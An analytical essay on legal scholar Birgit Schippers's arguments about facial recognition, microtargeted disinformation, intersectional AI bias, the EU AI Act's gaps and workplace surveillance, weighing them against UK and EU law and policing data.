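Schippers objects to facial recognition in public places partly because it invades people's privacy and partly because it may deter them from taking part in politics. The software compares an image of a face with stored images to identify a person or verify their identity. She listed ten objections to it in The Conversation on 21 August 2019, and her later work on elections and AI law discusses the political objections.

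### Ten objections to facial recognition

Several of the objections concern surveillance. CCTV already records people everywhere, but someone has to find the right clip before using it against a person. Schippers argues that facial recognition removes this obstacle, so the authorities could follow everyone's movements automatically. She also suspects that companies and police forces share pictures to build secret watchlists. As an example, she told agendaNi in 2020 that the Metropolitan Police had admitted passing images to the private King's Cross estate in London between 2016 and 2018.

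Her first legal objection is that in 2019 most countries had no legislation specifically on facial recognition. She also relies on the human rights principle that surveillance must be necessary and proportionate, which she takes to mean that the police should reserve it for serious crime. That rules out scanning everyone who walks past. Her objection that people have no chance to consent is weaker, because the police don't need a suspect's consent to take fingerprints either. If scanning a crowd were necessary and proportionate, the lack of consent would hardly make it wrong.

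Schippers's December 2018 article *Face recognition technology* gives a British example of the technology's errors. South Wales Police used the software at a Champions League football match in June 2017, and 2,297 of its 2,470 alerts, or 93%, were wrong. Schippers describes the 93% as a share of the images the police captured, but it is a share of the alerts, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, 50 of whom are on a watchlist. If the software finds 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it produces 45 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. More than two thirds of the alerts are then wrong, although the software wrongly flags only about 0.1% of the people scanned.

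A lot then depends on the officer who receives the alert. Schippers warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much, and wants trained people to make the decisions. She also warns that the errors affect some groups more than others. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and it wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up only about a fifth of Congress. Amazon replied that the testers had used a much lower confidence setting than it recommended to police.

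Schippers also argues that people who expect the state to identify them may stay away from demonstrations or avoid looking unconventional. Her remaining objections concern groups who already have reason to fear the authorities. Officers with a facial recognition app on a phone could use it mainly on ethnic minorities, and immigration agencies could use the software to find migrants.

### What about catching criminals?

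Police forces defend the technology by saying that it finds wanted people whom officers would otherwise miss. The Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, with only ten false alerts from more than three million faces. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. Ten cases are too few to establish bias, but the concern remains. Still, the software is much more accurate than what South Wales Police used in 2017.

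Schippers answered an earlier version of the police argument in 2020. She told agendaNi that she did not think the technology "particularly helpful to the police", because it would damage their relations with the communities they serve. That may be true, but she gives no evidence that the damage outweighs the benefit of the arrests. Her better answer, which she had already given in the 2018 article, is that the problem goes beyond technical faults, since even software that never made a mistake would identify everyone at a demonstration.

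Her position seems to have hardened. In 2018 she asked for effective oversight and said this did not mean adopting "a Luddite view". By 2020 she was welcoming a Scottish parliamentary committee's rejection of live facial recognition. She was also asking for independently verifiable evidence that the technology complied fully with human rights and equality law, which puts the burden of proof on the police.

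### What the law allows

In 2018 Schippers mentioned a case against South Wales Police, supported by the campaign group Liberty, which reached the Court of Appeal in 2020. The judges ruled that the force had acted unlawfully because it had left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. This supported two of her objections. But the judges rejected the argument that the scanning was disproportionate. They considered its effect on the claimant, Ed Bridges, negligible, and said that scanning many other people too did not give that effect more weight.

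The United Kingdom still had no statute specifically on police facial recognition when the Home Office began consulting on one in December 2025. Forces relied on general powers, limited by data protection, equality and human rights law. In January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had been examining AI more broadly, and Computer Weekly reported that witnesses in October 2025 criticised the government's "deregulatory" approach. The committee concluded on 14 September 2026 that the country needed an AI bill to protect human rights, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government made no commitments by the deadline for its reply.

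EU law is stricter. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people and certain victims, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. The police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing it, and they normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage.

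The Act also bans most uses of emotion recognition software, which claims to infer feelings from faces, voices or bodily signals, but only in workplaces and education. Schippers has called the spread of this technology in China "deeply worrying". Her concern about protest applies at least as much to police use, which the ban does not cover.

### Why does she look beyond privacy?

The judges in the Bridges case weighed the harm to each person separately, but Schippers is also interested in harm to people acting together. Her University of Strathclyde profile describes this as the effect of AI on the "collective exercise of political rights", meaning rights such as free expression, assembly and association.

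Schippers told agendaNi that there was already evidence of reluctance to protest under facial recognition cameras, especially among young people and ethnic minorities. The size of the effect is uncertain, because it is easier to ask people whether they would stay away than to count those who did. If cameras kept a fifth of the likely marchers away from a demonstration, a court might well call each person's loss of one afternoon's protest a small interference. But the organisers would lose a fifth of their crowd, and if most of the absentees belonged to minorities, the march would also look less like the population it speaks for. Adding up small losses of privacy misses these effects on the march as a whole.

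By then she had begun to apply the same approach to elections. In October 2019 she addressed a Council of Europe committee on AI and democratic governance, and in the abstract of *Artificial intelligence and democratic politics* (2020) she asks whether democracy can survive in the age of AI. She opens the article with Cambridge Analytica, a company that worked for Donald Trump's campaign in 2016. The company used data from over 50 million Facebook users, without their consent, to infer people's personalities and likely votes, and then sent swing voters messages chosen for them. Sending people political or commercial messages based on data about them individually is called microtargeting.

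### Is human rights law enough?

Five years later, Schippers returned to the subject in more detail in *Online Disinformation, Microtargeting, and Freedom of Expression* (2025), which is about deliberate falsehoods aimed at selected people. Her argument is about the effect of such disinformation on public debate. She concedes that researchers have not shown that disinformation significantly changes election results, and that companies may exaggerate what microtargeting can do.

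Schippers draws on the legal scholar Judit Bayer, who calls microtargeting a double harm because it harms both the people who receive a false message and those who never see it. For example, a party might infer from people's browsing that 5,000 voters in one town are anxious about their hospital, and send only those voters a false claim that a rival party plans to close the hospital. The rival and the local newspaper can't correct the claim because they don't know about it. Schippers concludes that microtargeting breaks up what Arendt called the shared world, which citizens need in order to argue about the same things.

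Parties have always told different voters different things, and a canvasser can lie. But canvassing is slow, and neighbours can tell each other what they heard. Microtargeting lets a party do the same thing cheaply to thousands of strangers, who may never learn that others received a different message.

Human rights law gives a government little power to stop the hospital message. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, and since *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976) the European Court of Human Rights has held that this includes ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". The court gives political speech the strongest protection, and in *Bowman* (1998) it said that free circulation of opinions and information was particularly important before an election. A ban would have to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Schippers infers that Article 10 may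 well protect disinformation.

She also writes that the court has no case law on disinformation, which is slightly too strong. In *Brzeziński v Poland* (2019), the court considered a fast-track Polish procedure against false election material and ruled in favour of the candidate whose pamphlet the national courts had restricted. The result still supports her inference.

Schippers doesn't think free speech settles the matter, because disinformation can also limit marginalised people's freedom of expression by driving them out of public debate. It can affect their privacy and right to assemble as well. But the Convention mainly binds states, and the party and platform in the example are private bodies. She therefore turns to EU laws that bind companies directly and regulate the data, the platform, the software or the advertising.

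The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data about political opinions. A regulator could therefore act against the party for how it picked the 5,000 voters, without ruling on whether the claim about the hospital was true. Schippers objects that the exceptions are wide. One covers political associations, and another covers opinions that people have made public themselves.

She expects less of the Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act mentions disinformation only in its recitals, which are introductory and not binding. Her view is a little harsh, because the duty to assess and reduce risks to elections is in the binding articles. The European Commission relied on that duty in December 2024 to investigate TikTok over Romania's presidential election.

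The AI Act would matter mainly if the party used a deepfake, such as a fake recording of its rival promising to close the hospital. The party would then have to disclose that the recording was artificial. The Act also classes AI intended to influence votes as high-risk, but exempts tools that only help to organise a campaign.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025, is closest to what Schippers wants. Campaigns now need people's explicit consent to use their personal data to target them online, and may not profile them with sensitive data such as political opinions. She objects that the regulation leaves out many private messages, for instance on WhatsApp, and that a foreign government spreading lies won't ask for consent. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. That removed a lot of microtargeting, but false claims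 can still spread in ordinary posts.

Schippers welcomes the spread of human rights protection into these other laws, but criticises their exemptions and weak enforcement. She also wants schools and others to teach people of all ages to judge what they read online and take part in political debate, though she leaves the details open. Her argument suggests a further difficulty with data protection law, which relies heavily on individual consent. Even if all 5,000 voters agreed to receive the hospital message, the rest of the town still wouldn't see it.

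### Gender and intersectional discrimination

Schippers also asks how AI affects groups with protected characteristics such as sex or race. In January 2025 she published "Just AI? Gender, power, and intersectional discrimination", a chapter in a collection on AI and work. Intersectional discrimination is disadvantage that arises from a combination of characteristics, such as sex and race.

In the 2018 article, Schippers described how Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that facial recognition software failed on her dark-skinned face. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru also tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate among the programs was under 1% for lighter-skinned men and about 35% for darker-skinned women. A company that checked its results only for women as a whole and for dark-skinned people as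 a whole would have underestimated how often its program failed on darker-skinned women. Schippers made the same point in 2019, writing that such systems misidentify people of colour and "especially women of colour".

### Gaps in the AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems by risk, from those it bans to those it barely regulates. In their ten-page report *The European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schippers, Ferreira and Veiga (2024) assess how well it protects fundamental rights. The abstract mentions a list of gaps and recommendations but doesn't name any. But Schippers's 2025 chapter draws on the report and gives a good idea of her criticisms.

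She finds a "substantial gap" between the Act's commitment to human rights and its binding rules, which contain many exemptions. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess its effect on fundamental rights, but most other companies do not have to. The Act leaves measures to protect vulnerable groups and gender equality to voluntary codes. Its aims of protecting rights and building a single market for AI can also conflict. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), describes how organisations may use AI without fully understanding its risks, which makes harm harder to put right.

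Later proposals went in the opposite direction from the one Schippers favours. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems. It also proposed that providers should no longer have to register a system that falls into a high-risk category if they have decided it is not high-risk. In February 2026 the digital rights group Access Now urged legislators to keep the registration duty, arguing that it stops providers from evading the Act's main obligations. Without it, outsiders would find it much harder to learn that a provider had exempted itself.

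### Advice on surveillance at work and biometrics

Her most specific proposals are about employers. In *Human Rights at Work*, Molnar, Schippers and Thompson (2023) gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights about software that monitors employees. This software can record keystrokes, take screenshots, track a worker's location and use facial recognition, sometimes in secret. They argue that using it on people who work from home is neither necessary nor proportionate, since employers have less intrusive ways to supervise them. They also found security weaknesses in several of these programs that could expose company secrets and workers' private messages.

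They asked for a moratorium on the software, changes to data protection law and a workers' bill of rights with an enforceable right to privacy. The moratorium goes further than their argument, which is mostly about remote work and does not show that a bank, for example, should stop monitoring its traders' office computers. Their account of the law is also uneven, because they write that employers must obtain consent, then explain that most would probably rely on "legitimate interests" instead. They are more convincing when they argue that consent means little because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

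She advised Parliament again in 2024, when the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) interviewed her as an expert on regulation for a briefing on biometric technologies, according to the University of Strathclyde's *Law School expert Birgit Schippers contributes to UK Parliament work*. POST thanked her alongside regulators, campaigners and other academics, so the briefing is not evidence of her own recommendations.

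Schippers now advises the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute on their biometrics project. Her role runs until March 2028, according to the University of Strathclyde's *ALI-ELI Project on Principles for the Governance of Biometrics*. The project's principles won't be legally binding, but legislators and judges can draw on them.

### Has she warned about losing control of AI?

Schippers has taken no known public position on whether advanced AI could escape human control. The abstract of the 2024 report mentions "fears over a loss of human control and autonomy" among the concerns that led to regulation, but doesn't say whether she and her co-authors share them. When she calls for "meaningful control" in the 2019 article, she means that a trained person should decide what to do about a facial recognition match.
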